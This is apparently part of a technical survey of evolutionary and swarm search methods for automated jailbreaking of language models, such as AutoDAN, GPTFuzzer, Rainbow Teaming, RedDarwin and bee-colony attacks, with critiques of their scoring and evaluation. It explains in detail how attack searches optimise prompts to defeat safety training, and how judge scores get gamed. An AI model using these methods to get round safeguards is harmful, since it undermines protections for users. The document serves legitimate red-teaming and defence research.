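Scoring responses by similarity of meaning gives a finer scale. Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared the embedding of each response with that of a reference answer to the same request. They took the reference answers from a model without safety training, but warn that some may be refusals, in which case a refusal by the target model would score well. The average scores were also close together. Unaltered requests to Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.58 even though about 86% of them failed, and the average after the search was only 0.63.

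A language model or classifier can instead rate how fully the response meets the request. Huang and colleagues combine a rating from 0 to 5 with a check for refusal words. *Red-TTT* (2026) uses a classifier's confidence that the response is harmful, which distinguishes candidates before any of them crosses the threshold for success. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) rates several aspects of each response separately and uses the ratings to decide whether to change strategy. These scores follow the success criterion more closely than scores that take less compute, but each needs another model call, and the rating model makes mistakes.

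Moderation services offer ready-made scores for categories such as toxicity or illicit advice. In their comparison of distance measures, Shelar and Desell use OpenAI's "illicit" score and multiply it by 0.85 if the response is a refusal. Moderation scores don't take account of what the user asked for, so an insulting refusal could score higher for toxicity than a polite, accurate guide to fraud. The provider may also change the scale by updating the service during a test.

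Many searches combine several signals. Sun and Karafili, at the University of Southampton, add three:

$$F = 0.2\, f_s(x, q) + 0.8\, g\big(f_h(x, y)\big) + b.$$

Here $f_s$ measures how close in meaning the candidate prompt $x$ is to the harmful request $q$, which discourages the search from drifting off the subject. The safety classifier Llama Guard rates the harmfulness of the prompt and response $y$ together to give $f_h$, and $g$ rescales this rating to spread out the higher values. The bonus $b$ adds 0.1 when the response contains words or list markers typical of a helpful answer.

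A weighted sum like this fixes in advance how much of one quality to give up for another. EvoJail instead treats high ASR and low response perplexity, a measure of fluency, as separate objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Suppose candidate A has an ASR of 60% and a perplexity of 8, B has 50% and 5, and C has 40% and 9. A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so the search keeps both. The set of candidates that no other dominates is called the Pareto front.

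Hong, Wang and colleagues compare methods by hypervolume, the area that a method's candidates dominate, measured from a fixed worst-case point. A larger area means better combinations of the two objectives. EvoJail had the largest area in 15 of 18 tests (three target models, each with six sets of requests). It lost the other three, all on GPT-4.1 Nano, to a hand-designed method. The comparison favours EvoJail because hypervolume measures what EvoJail was optimising, while the six other methods ran with default settings. On new requests, combinations of EvoJail's attacks led in four of six tests. Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of quality here, since a well-written refusal would score well too.

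### The flat-score problem

A search can only improve on its candidates if some score better than others. For example, a prompt might have four features, such as tone and length, each with ten possible settings. Only one setting of each feature works, and the target model complies fully only when all four are right.

With a yes-or-no score, 9,999 of the 10,000 combinations score 0. A prompt with three correct settings scores the same as one with none, so the search can do no better than guess. If it never repeated a combination, it would need about 5,000 calls on average.

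Now suppose a five-level score gives 0 for a flat refusal, 1 for a refusal with an explanation, 2 for general remarks on the subject, 3 for partial help and 4 for full help, and that each correct setting raises the response by one level. The search can adjust one feature at a time and keep any change that raises the score. It needs at most 37 calls, one for the starting prompt and up to nine for each of the four features. With real prompts, features interact and the same prompt can draw different responses, but the advantage still comes from scoring partial progress.

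The problem also affects the training of attacker models. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, have an attacker model make 12 attempts at each goal and compare them with one another. Attempt $i$ affects the training in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 12 rewards. If all 12 fail equally, every $A_i$ is 0 and the attacker model learns nothing. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes this happening with yes-or-no rewards against the most robust models.

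But a graded score doesn't always do better. Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran the same search with each kind of score. The graded score was similarity to the reference answer, and the yes-or-no score was whether that similarity was above 0.7. The table gives the average ASR over five runs.

| Target model | Unaltered requests | Yes-or-no score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
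| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The graded score did slightly better on the two Llama models, though the confidence intervals overlap, and clearly worse on the other two. It also did better in every test with added safety filters. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that successes on the Llama models were too rare for a yes-or-no score to guide the search well, whereas on easier models the graded score could mislead it. They counted a response as successful if its similarity was at least 0.7 and it contained no refusal words, which is almost exactly what the yes-or-no search optimized for. This may also help explain why the yes-or-no score did better on the other two models.

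A graded score can also plateau. Sun and Karafili ran their search for 64 generations on one very difficult request and found long stretches with no improvement. Researchers in software testing call a change neutral if it produces a different candidate with the same score (*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, 2025). A tester can check for this problem by scoring a few dozen varied candidates before the main search. If nearly all of them get the same score, a finer score is likely to help more than more attempts.

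### When the score rewards the wrong thing

The extra detail in a graded score is useful only if it tracks real progress, because the search optimizes the score even where the two differ. Take two invented responses under the Southampton formula, both to prompts with a similarity of 0.7 to the request. The first opens eagerly and gives a numbered list with nothing usable in it. Its rescaled harmfulness is 0.15 and it gets the bonus, for a total of 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.36. The second gives some real help in plain prose. Its harmfulness is 0.25 with no bonus, for a total of 0.14 + 0.20 = 0.34. The search therefore ranks the empty list higher and will go on to produce more like it. The empty list would also count as a success in Sun and Karafili's final results, which were scored only by checking for refusal phrases.

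Ratings by a capable language model have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues, at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to score attacks on filters for financial chatbots. From the attacks it scored as successes, they picked out 274 where its stated reasons suggested that it had rewarded the wrong thing. One of the researchers read all 274 and found that none had achieved its goal. The paper illustrates the error with an imaginary attack meant to obtain a cake recipe. The chatbot instead reveals somebody's email address and phone number, and the model scoring the attack calls it a success. The disclosure is a real failure, but not the one the attack was meant to test. Because the researchers selected suspicious cases, the 274 don't show how common such errors are.

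A second model rejected 223 of the 274 false successes, but on a broader sample it accepted only about two-thirds of the successes that Opus had credited. That sample had no human labels, so it is unclear how many of the rest were mistakes by Opus and how many were real successes that the second model missed.

A search can also score well by leaving out the hard part of the task. In another of the bank's tests, the attacker model had to include a particular piece of personal information in a text without a detector flagging it. A text that omitted the information would also get past the detector and look like a successful attack, so Liu and colleagues give no credit unless the information is there.

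Reading the highest-scoring responses early in the search will expose many of these errors before later candidates build on them. The final judge should also be independent of the guiding score, or the same mistakes will inflate the reported ASR. *Diagnose Before You Refine* uses separate evaluators for its final results. *Red-TTT* takes its main guiding signal from HarmBench's classifier and also reports success rates from a HarmBench-based evaluation, so a response that the classifier wrongly scores highly during the search may be counted as a success at the end.

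## Evolutionary search over prompts

Besides variation operators and a guiding score, the search needs a rule for choosing which candidates to change next. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates and, as in natural selection, create new ones mainly from those that score well.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm is the best-known evolutionary search method. Suppose a tester is working on one harmful request and divides every candidate prompt into three parts, as Sun and Karafili do. Candidate A consists of parts A1, A2 and A3, and candidate B of B1, B2 and B3. The guiding score runs from 0 to 10, and the search stops when a response scores 8 or more.

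The tester starts with an initial population of six varied candidates and sends each to the target model once.

| Candidate | Score | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30% |
| B | 5 | 25% |
| C | 4 | 20% |
| D | 3 | 15% |
| E | 2 | 10% |
| F | 0 | 0% |

The algorithm then selects parents at random, favouring the better candidates. The simplest rule makes candidate $i$'s chance proportional to its score $s_i$:

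$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The six scores add up to 20, so each draw picks A with probability 6/20 and never picks F.

Five pairs of parents produce five new candidates. Crossover gives each child parts from both parents, and mutation then changes a word in some of the children. A fills the sixth place unchanged. Keeping the best candidates in this way is called elitism, and it ensures that the best recorded score never falls.

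| New candidate | Parents | Parts | Mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | A1, A2, A3 | – | 6 (carried over) |
| G | A and C | A1, C2, A3 | – | 7 |
| H | B and A | B1, A2, B3 | One word in B3 | 4 |
| I | B and D | B1, B2, D3 | – | 5 |
| J | C and B | C1, B2, C3 | One word in C1 | 3 |
| K | A and E | A1, A2, E3 | – | 6 |

The average score has risen from 3.3 to 5.2, and the best from 6 to 7. No response has reached 8, so the algorithm selects parents from the new population and repeats the process until one does or the query budget runs out. The first generation used six calls and each later one uses five, so a budget of 160 calls would allow 30 more generations. Later generations use one fewer call because the algorithm doesn't test A again, but if A's 6 was a lucky response, elitism keeps a mediocre prompt in the population.

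The selection rule determines how strongly the search favours the highest-scoring prompts. A common alternative, the softmax, replaces each $s_i$ in the formula with $e^{s_i}$. With the same six scores, A's chance of being selected rises from 30% to 64%. If the tester had scored the prompts from 0 to 1, it would be only 21%, because the softmax depends on the scale of the scores. Strong selection makes quick progress, but the population can soon fill up with near-copies of one prompt. To prevent this, Sun and Karafili add ten new candidates after each generation, and these compete for places in a population of ten.

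### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy drops crossover and the random choice of parents. In a $(\mu + \lambda)$ strategy, $\mu$ parents produce $\lambda$ children by mutation alone, and the best $\mu$ of the parents and children combined become the next parents. Sun and Karafili used two parents and 14 children. Because only mutation creates new prompts, they let it change up to 45% of a prompt's words, compared with 30% in their genetic algorithm.

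An evolution strategy with two parents would keep A and B from the six candidates above and discard the rest, losing C2, the part that went into the best child. Crossover is most useful when, as here, a part works well alongside different parts. If the parts of a prompt work only together, exchanging them mostly does damage, and mutating the best prompts is safer.

In another version, written $(\mu, \lambda)$, only the children can become the next parents. This can lose a good prompt, but it also removes a parent whose high score was due to luck.

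### AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer

Two methods from late 2023 are early examples of adapting these ideas to jailbreaks. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu et al., 2023) started from a human-written jailbreak prompt and had a language model reword it to create the initial population. This gave the search a head start and kept the prompts readable, unlike the token strings that GCG produces.

AutoDAN searches at two levels, treating a prompt as a series of sentences and a sentence as a series of words. It starts at the word level, where it gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then averages this with the word's score from the previous round to smooth out fluctuations. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. At the sentence level, the search keeps the best prompts, picks other parents by softmax, swaps sentences between them and has a language model reword some of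 the results. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary genetic algorithm stopped improving while the two-level version continued to improve.

AutoDAN guides its search with the log-probability of a compliant opening phrase, the same score that GCG optimises. It doesn't need gradients, but it does need the probability of a phrase that the model may never produce. An interface that returns only text can't supply this probability, and one that returns probabilities for a few likely tokens may not either. AutoDAN is therefore grey-box under the stricter definition of black-box access, though Sun and Karafili call it white-box.

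*GPTFUZZER* (2023) works from the text of responses alone. It adapts fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program altered inputs until something breaks. The search keeps a pool of prompts, called seeds, and repeatedly chooses one to mutate. To make that choice, it arranges the seeds in a tree, with the original prompts just below the root and later ones below the prompts they came from. Starting at the root, it moves to the child with the highest value of

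$$u_i = \bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n_i + 1}},$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the child's average reward, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N$ is the number of visits to its parent. The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours prompts it has rarely tried.

Suppose $N$ is 20 and $c$ is 0.5. One child has an average reward of 0.6 after 15 visits, so its value is 0.91. Another has an average of 0.4 after four visits, but its value is 0.95, so the search tries it next. The search continues down the tree in this way, with a fixed chance of stopping at each step so that older prompts can also be selected again. Successes deeper in the tree receive smaller rewards, down to a set minimum, which discourages the search from endlessly refining one line of descent.

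### The Southampton comparison

Researchers at the University of Southampton directly compared a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy and AutoDAN's approach, and reported two sets of results. The first is in the abstract of Sun's unpublished undergraduate dissertation, *Automated Adversarial Prompts Generation Against Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), and the second is in a later paper by Sun and Karafili.

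| Method | ASR in the dissertation | ASR in the later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box genetic algorithm | 28.7% | 23.5% |
| Black-box evolution strategy | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| AutoDAN, ordinary genetic algorithm | – | 37.9% |
| White-box hierarchical genetic algorithm (AutoDAN in the later paper) | 32.7% | 61.3% |

The dissertation's abstract describes the targets only as "well-aligned models" and calls the black-box results comparable to the white-box result. In the later paper, hierarchical AutoDAN, which has access to token likelihoods, succeeds about twice as often as the evolution strategy against Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt. The later paper's figures deserve more weight because it documents its methods and the abstract doesn't.

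Even so, the later comparison has several problems. The black-box searches ran for at most eight generations, with populations of ten for the genetic algorithm and 14 for the evolution strategy. At one call per population member per generation, the limits are 80 and 112 calls per request, so the evolution strategy may have won partly because it had more attempts. The success rates are also based only on a check for refusal phrases.

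It is also unclear whether all the methods were tested on the same requests. Sun and Karafili state that the comparison with AutoDAN uses AdvBench's harmful requests. But the black-box success rates match those they report for a different AdvBench file of 574 harmful strings, and the running times match to the second. AdvBench's creators wrote those strings as outputs for a model to reproduce, so a response without a refusal may be weak evidence of a jailbreak.

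AutoDAN's score varies widely between tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, cite a HarmBench result of 0.5% for AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B, compared with 61.3% in a test at Southampton. The two tests used different requests and judges.

All four methods in the Southampton paper scored between 98.7% and 100% on the less resistant Vicuna. Sun and Karafili found that searches on the easier models often ended within a few generations, which suggests that much of the success came from the initial population. Comparing the algorithms requires requests on which the starting prompts fail.

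### Mapping varied failures

All of these methods look for the highest-scoring prompt. Shelar and Desell warn that optimising a single harm score can lead the search to keep selecting the same kind of attack. Quality-diversity search aims instead for a collection of prompts that are both effective and different from one another. It describes each prompt $x$ by a set of features $d(x)$ and looks for the best prompt with each combination of features $z$:

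$$x_z^* = \arg\max_{x:\, d(x) = z} f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the prompt's guiding score.

The most common algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the prompts in a grid called an archive. Each cell holds the best prompt found for one combination of features. The algorithm compares a new prompt only with the one already in its cell, so a moderately good prompt of an unusual kind can stay in the archive.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied MAP-Elites to jailbreaks, using a 100-cell grid that crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles.

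1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive, then pick a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt, first for the new cell's risk category and then for its style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target model, and have a judge model decide whether the response is less safe than the one that the cell's current prompt draws.
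5. Keep the winner in the cell.

Directly comparing two responses can identify a better prompt that a fixed scale would miss once a prompt has the maximum score. The judge compared each pair several times, reversing the order in some comparisons, and the majority verdict decided the result.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified the responses to about 92% of the archived prompts as unsafe for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts that the search kept, so they are not success rates on a fixed list of requests.

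Samvelyan and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the method on Llama 2 7B. One generated new prompts without using those in the archive, and the other changed prompts only within their own cells. The full method beat both. All three versions used the same attacker model, so this is good evidence that reusing prompts across categories helped.

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a successor, used a finer 25-by-25 grid, placing prompts according to how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. A language model rated both features. Two judge models scored each response from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score counted. The table compares MAP-Elites with three other black-box methods, each with 15,000 calls per target model. A harmful cell is one whose score is above 0.5.

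| Method | Llama 3 8B: cells filled | Harmful cells | GPT-OSS-20B: cells filled | Harmful cells | GPT-5 Mini: cells filled | Harmful cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 5% | 30 | 1% | 3 | 9% | 0 |
| TAP | 42% | 255 | 26% | 68 | 30% | 0 |
| PAIR | 61% | 291 | 63% | 73 | 59% | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63% | 370 | 36% | 146 | 72% | 0 |

MAP-Elites found more harmful cells than any other method on both models that had any. On GPT-OSS-20B it found twice as many as PAIR while filling far fewer cells overall. The measure favours MAP-Elites, which is designed to fill cells with high-scoring prompts, while PAIR and TAP search for a single success. The paper contains at least one impossible number. It reports 173 harmful cells for the white-box method GCG on Llama 3 8B, although GCG filled only 45 cells, or 7.2% of the grid.

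For a defender, such a map can be more useful than a single successful prompt. The number of harmful cells shows how widespread the problem is. The best prompts don't show this, since all the black-box methods in the table reached the maximum score on Llama 3 8B. If a company trains its model to refuse only the one prompt it knows about, the model may still fail in hundreds of other cells without the company knowing. With an archive, the company can see which combinations the model fails on, train on examples from many of them, and run the same prompts again after each update. Samvelyan and colleagues found that training on prompts from Rainbow Teaming made a model more resistant to later rounds of the same attack, without reducing its general abilities.

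Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, likewise argues that a map is more useful to defenders than one overall number. However, the supporting experiment is weak because it used one vague placeholder instead of specific harmful requests, scored responses mainly by refusal phrases, and filled only 36 of 216 cells.

Even a full map covers only the features that its designers chose. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that grade reasoning, not chatbots, notes that its own 5-by-5 grid doesn't cover everything that text can do. Prompts in different cells may also be near-copies with different labels. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies MAP-Elites to AI agents, therefore measures variety separately in the agents' actions and in the wording and meaning of the prompts. Shelar and Desell replace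 the fixed grid with groups of linked prompts, which determine which prompts breed together.

### Evolving the attack procedure

In 2026, several groups moved from evolving individual prompts to evolving the methods that produce them. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves complete attack programs. Each program takes a harmful request, calls an attacker model to write candidate prompts, tests them on the target model and chooses the next step. GPT-5 writes the programs, given earlier ones and their success rates. It writes three programs in each of ten generations. The system tries each program on 16 requests, then tests the best one on 50 and adds it to an archive.

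On HarmBench, the best programs reached attack success rates of 96% on Llama 2 7B, 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3 8B. The same HarmBench classifier guided the search and scored these results. Average scores from StrongREJECT's judge, which rates response quality from 0 to 1, were 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85, so many of the successes were far from complete answers. Across seven commercial models, the program evolved against Llama 2 succeeded on 85% of requests and averaged 324 queries per success, while the one evolved against Qwen3 succeeded on 70% and averaged 49 queries.

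REPRO is closer to a conventional genetic algorithm because it keeps a population of 24 prompts. It adds a library of rewriting strategies that changes as the search runs. It chooses among these strategies based on their past success, their relevance to the latest failure and a bonus for rarely tried ones. A small model, Mistral 7B, rewrites the prompts and can add strategies to the library. For crossover, the same model combines what worked in two or three parents.

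Alotaibi and Ahmed report an ASR of 100% on 36 target models, but they acknowledge that the search runs until its own judge accepts a response, and that the same judge supplies the final result. Across the 211 requests with recorded query counts, the median search took 24 calls, which is the size of the starting population, so more than half of the searches ended before any evolution took place. The starting population often included up to eight prompts derived from successes on earlier requests. At the other extreme, one search took 5,589 calls.

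*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds the most on earlier research. It turns 47 published jailbreak methods into programs with a common format, called skills. A coding agent then revises one skill, combines two or invents a new one. The agent keeps a revised skill only if its average ASR on four development models is higher than the original's. A combined skill has to beat the two it came from, and a new one has to beat related skills.

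To choose parents for combination, RedDarwin looks at how well their offspring have done. For each skill $i$, it draws a random value

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}\Big(1 + \sum_c R(c),\; 1 + \sum_c \big(1 - R(c)\big)\Big),$$

where the sums run over the skill's offspring $c$, and $R(c)$ is an offspring's average ASR. The skills with the highest draws become parents. Three offspring with ASRs of 90%, 80% and 70% give a Beta(3.4, 1.6) distribution, with a mean of 0.68. A skill with no offspring has a mean of 0.5, but its draws are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it still gets chances. This rule can favour a weak attack that contains a useful component.

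Revision improved 44 of the 47 skills and raised their average ASR from 18.8% to 47.3%. Ma and colleagues then froze the collection and tested a selection on 50 StrongREJECT requests not used in the search. Eleven evolved skills averaged 76.3% across seven target models, compared with 38.5% for the five best original skills. On the three models that were new to the system, the averages were 64.6% and 37.5%, so the improvement wasn't confined to the development models.

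### Separating evolution from a stronger model

These gains could come from the evolutionary search or from a capable language model making many attempts. The controls in the three papers only partly separate these explanations.

In AgenticRed, the better of the two starting programs scored 50% on Llama 2 7B and the best evolved program scored 96%. Both used Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker, so the attacker model doesn't explain the gain. The gain depended on the model that designs the programs. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1 in that role, the results barely improved on the starting programs. Progress also stopped after the second generation when they removed the better starting program.

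The test of selection is harder to interpret. Writing one program per generation instead of three lowered the best ASR by six percentage points, but it also cut the total number of programs from 30 to 10. The test lacked a control in which GPT-5 writes 30 programs independently from the same starting material and only the best is kept.

REPRO has the most detailed ablation study. Alotaibi and Ahmed removed one component at a time, keeping the attacker model the same and clearing everything learned from earlier runs. They ran each version for up to 100 iterations on each of 50 JailbreakBench requests.

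| Version | ASR on GPT-4o mini | ASR on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full REPRO | 100% | 98% |
| No analysis of failures | 100% | 94% |
| No crossover | 90% | 90% |
| Random choice of strategy | 88% | 90% |
| No elitism | 90% | 94% |

Crossover and the learned choice of strategy appear to help by four to six requests out of 50. Each version ran only once, and no single difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All five versions evolve prompts in some form, so the table doesn't show how REPRO compares with repeated sampling from the same attacker model at the same query budget.

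RedDarwin comes closest to isolating the effect of the evolved skills. Ma and colleagues tested the same coding agent, Kimi, with different sets of skills, allowing it ten calls per request to one commercial model. It succeeded on 25% of requests with no skills, 50% with the original 47 and 75% with the evolved ones added. Since the agent was the same each time, its ability alone can't explain the increase. But there were only 20 requests, so each increase represents five more successes.

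The evolved skills may also benefit from extra computation, since in one revision the agent replaced a fixed rule with a call to a helper model. The ten skills that the agent invented without assigned parents averaged 83.2% on the development models, compared with 47.3% for revised skills. The agent could consult existing skills and past results while inventing them, but this result suggests that its own knowledge contributes a great deal.

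Studies of evolving programs for other tasks suggest that evolutionary prompt search needs better controls. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods matched or beat evolutionary ones in every area tested, including mathematical bounds and the design of AI agents. On the mathematical problems, the search space mattered far more than the algorithm. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens, so independent sampling could make five to seven times as many attempts. With Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 writing the programs, evolution won by 1–7% on one geometry problem and 17–26% on another.

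The ranking of evolutionary methods can depend on how many times each one is run. On one problem in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), AdaEvolve had the best expected result from a single run, but EvoX overtook it when the comparison used the best of 40 runs. Testers choosing between attack algorithms should therefore compare them over several runs, with the same total budget as the real test.

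## Swarm algorithms applied to prompts

Swarm algorithms also keep a group of candidates, but they were designed to move candidates rather than breed them. A natural swarm, such as a flock of birds, is a group of simple agents that together produce complex behaviour without central control (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*). In optimisation, the agents are candidate solutions.

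### How a particle moves

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995 for problems whose solutions are lists of numbers. Each particle has a position $x$ and a velocity $v$, which is the step it takes next. The algorithm records the best position that each particle has visited, $p$, and the best that any particle has visited, $g$. In the usual modern form, the new velocity and position are

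$$v' = w v + c_1 r_1 (p - x) + c_2 r_2 (g - x), \qquad x' = x + v'.$$

The first term carries over part of the previous step. The second pulls the particle towards its own best position, and the third towards the swarm's. The constants $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of each term, while $r_1$ and $r_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose a search has two numbers to set. A particle is at $(2, 8)$ with velocity $(1, 0)$, its own best position is $(4, 6)$, and the swarm's best is $(8, 2)$. With $w = 0.5$, $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and random numbers that all happen to be 0.5,

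$$v' = 0.5\,(1, 0) + 0.5\,(2, -2) + 0.5\,(6, -6) = (4.5, -4),$$

so the particle moves to $(6.5, 4)$. If it scores better there than at $(4, 6)$, the new position becomes its own best and the second term is zero on the next move. With the same random numbers, the next velocity is $(3, -3)$, which takes the particle to $(9.5, 1)$. It has overshot the swarm's best position, and this is useful, because momentum carries particles into areas that none of them has tried.

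### From numbers to text

These equations subtract positions, multiply the differences by fractions and add the results. This works for numbers, but no text lies halfway between "Suggest a quick dinner for two" and "Plan a cheap picnic". A tester could average the embeddings of the two prompts, but the average may not correspond to any sentence, and a black-box interface accepts only text.

The usual solution is to describe each prompt as a row of separate choices. "Move halfway towards the best" then becomes "copy each of the best prompt's choices with probability one half". For example, a dinner prompt might specify Thai food, a formal tone and a numbered list, while the best prompt so far has Italian food, a friendly tone and a paragraph. Moving halfway might give Italian food, a formal tone and a paragraph.

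This is crossover with the best candidate always as one parent. It also loses the momentum that took the particle past $(8, 2)$, because nothing lies beyond "Italian" in the direction away from "Thai". The other common replacement, swapping a part for a random alternative, is mutation.

Each move also takes longer in a prompt search. A swarm searching over numbers can often make thousands of quick moves, but every new prompt needs at least one call to a language model, so prompt searches use very small swarms for only a few rounds. Rahman and colleagues measured the slowdown from using a language model in a simulation of flocking birds, which involved no prompt search. Thirty short runs with three birds took 3.5 seconds with ordinary code and 1,054 seconds when a language model applied the rules.

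### The bee colony method

Derviş Karaboga proposed the artificial bee colony algorithm in 2005, also for numerical optimization. "Employed bees" try a small change to every candidate, and "onlooker bees" try more changes to the better ones. A changed candidate replaces the old one only if it scores better. "Scout bees" replace candidates that have gone too long without improving.

Liu, Hou and Sui (2025), in *Let the Bees Find the Weak Spots*, adapted the algorithm to multi-turn tests, in which the attack is a conversation. Each candidate is a sequence of strategies from a fixed list, which an attacker model turns into messages using information from the target model's earlier responses. The score that guides the search rates the final response from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (fully harmful). They describe the task as finding the shortest successful route through a network of strategies, where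 the value of each step depends on the steps before it.

Their published pseudocode works as follows.

1. Create a population of random paths, each with at most three strategies, and score them.
2. Draw a few paths at random and select the best of them. Repeat this several times. (This is called tournament selection.)
3. Replace the selected paths with mutated copies, each with one strategy exchanged or one added at the end, and score the copies.
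4. Replace any path that has gone too long without a change with a new random one, unless it has the top score.
5. Return to step 2 until a path reaches the target score or the rounds run out.

This procedure is close to a genetic algorithm without crossover. The restarts in step 4 resemble the new candidates that Sun and Karafili add to their population after each generation. The procedure omits Karaboga's rule, which changes a candidate using the difference between two candidates.

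Taken literally, the pseudocode also has two faults. Step 3 discards the selected paths even if the mutated copies are worse, so the search can lose its best path. The counter that should trigger restarts stays at zero, so the search would never restart. The program that produced the results may well differ from the pseudocode.

Liu and colleagues support the method with an upper bound on the expected number of rounds, $\tau$, needed to reach the success level $a$ from a starting level $s_0$:

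$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \le \sum_{\ell=s_0}^{a-1} \frac{1}{\eta_\ell\, q_\ell}.$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the minimum chance of progress in a round that starts at level $\ell$, and $\eta_\ell$ is the minimum number of levels gained when progress occurs. If every round has a 50% chance of gaining one level, going from level 1 to level 5 takes at most eight rounds on average. The same bound applies to any search that progresses at this rate and never falls back a level, so it doesn't favor bee algorithms over other methods.

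The experiments used JailbreakBench's harmful requests. They ran a population of five for up to three rounds against most targets, and a population of ten for up to five rounds against Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. The table compares the results with those for GOAT, a method in which an attacker model chooses its strategy as the conversation develops. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

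| Target model | Bee colony: ASR | Average queries | GOAT: ASR | Queries charged | Queries if it stopped at the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 27.9 | 85.3% | 50 | At most 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 27.7 | 96.5% | 50 | At most 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 27.5 | 91% | 50 | At most 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 10.3 | 91.6% | 50 | At most 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 36.6 | 87.9% | 50 | At most 23 |

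The bee colony algorithm has high success rates, but its advantage in queries comes largely from how queries were counted. GOAT and another competing method, Crescendo, get ten five-turn conversations per request and succeed if any conversation works. Liu and colleagues counted all 50 queries for both methods every time, even if the first conversation had succeeded, while their own search stopped as soon as it reached its target.

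If each conversation has the same independent chance $p$ of success, an ASR of $A$ after ten conversations implies that $p = 1 - (1 - A)^{1/10}$. Stopping at the first success would then take an average of $5A/p$ queries. For GOAT on Llama 3.1 8B, $p$ is 28.5% and the average is 17. If some requests are easier than others, the average is lower. By this rough estimate, GOAT would need fewer queries than the bee colony on four of the five models.

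The ASRs are not fully comparable either. Liu and colleagues copied the figures for GCG, PAIR and a random-search method from JailbreakBench's public leaderboard, which uses its own judge, but scored the responses to their own attacks with a small model trained for StrongREJECT. They name no separate final judge, so they probably used the same model to guide the search and to decide which attacks had succeeded.

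On GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of the successful jailbreaks may have come from the random starting paths. The whole search averaged 10.3 queries, and scoring the first five paths alone would take ten on average if paths of one, two and three strategies are equally common and each turn takes one query.

Liu and colleagues also found that the five categories of harm with the highest ASRs needed the fewest queries. One would expect this from any search that stops when it succeeds, because easy requests succeed more often and finish sooner. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that it runs against the usual trade-off between success and the number of queries.

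### The fruit fly method

Fruit fly optimisation alternates between small random moves, named after smell, and moves towards the best known position, named after sight. Huang and colleagues used it to choose one option from each of their eight lists. Their search has a population of five and runs for at most five rounds.

The smell step shifts every choice up or down its list by a random number of places. The vision step then replaces each choice with the best candidate's choice with probability

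$$\beta_t = \beta_0 + (1 - \beta_0)\frac{t}{N},$$

where $t$ counts the rounds from zero and $N$ is the maximum number of rounds. If $\beta_0$ is 0.5, the probability rises from 50% in the first round to 90% in the fifth. The search keeps every new candidate, however badly it scores, so the scores affect only which candidate the others copy and when the search stops.

If the order of a list is arbitrary, the smell step is no better than randomly changing the option. For example, in the alphabetical list "Indian, Italian, Mexican, Thai", moving one place from Italian leads to Indian or Mexican, but sorting by popularity would give Italian different neighbours.

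A third rule, called Cauchy mutation, is meant to make occasional large jumps after two rounds without improvement. It draws a random number from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, and rounds it down to get the number of places to shift. With the published scale of 0.2, the result is no shift about 44% of the time and a shift of one place back another 44%. All other shifts make up about 13%. The search doesn't test the mutated candidates directly either, because the next smell step changes them first.

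Huang and colleagues report an ASR of 100% on all six target models for 50 AdvBench requests, with an average of 1.12 to 2.38 queries per request.

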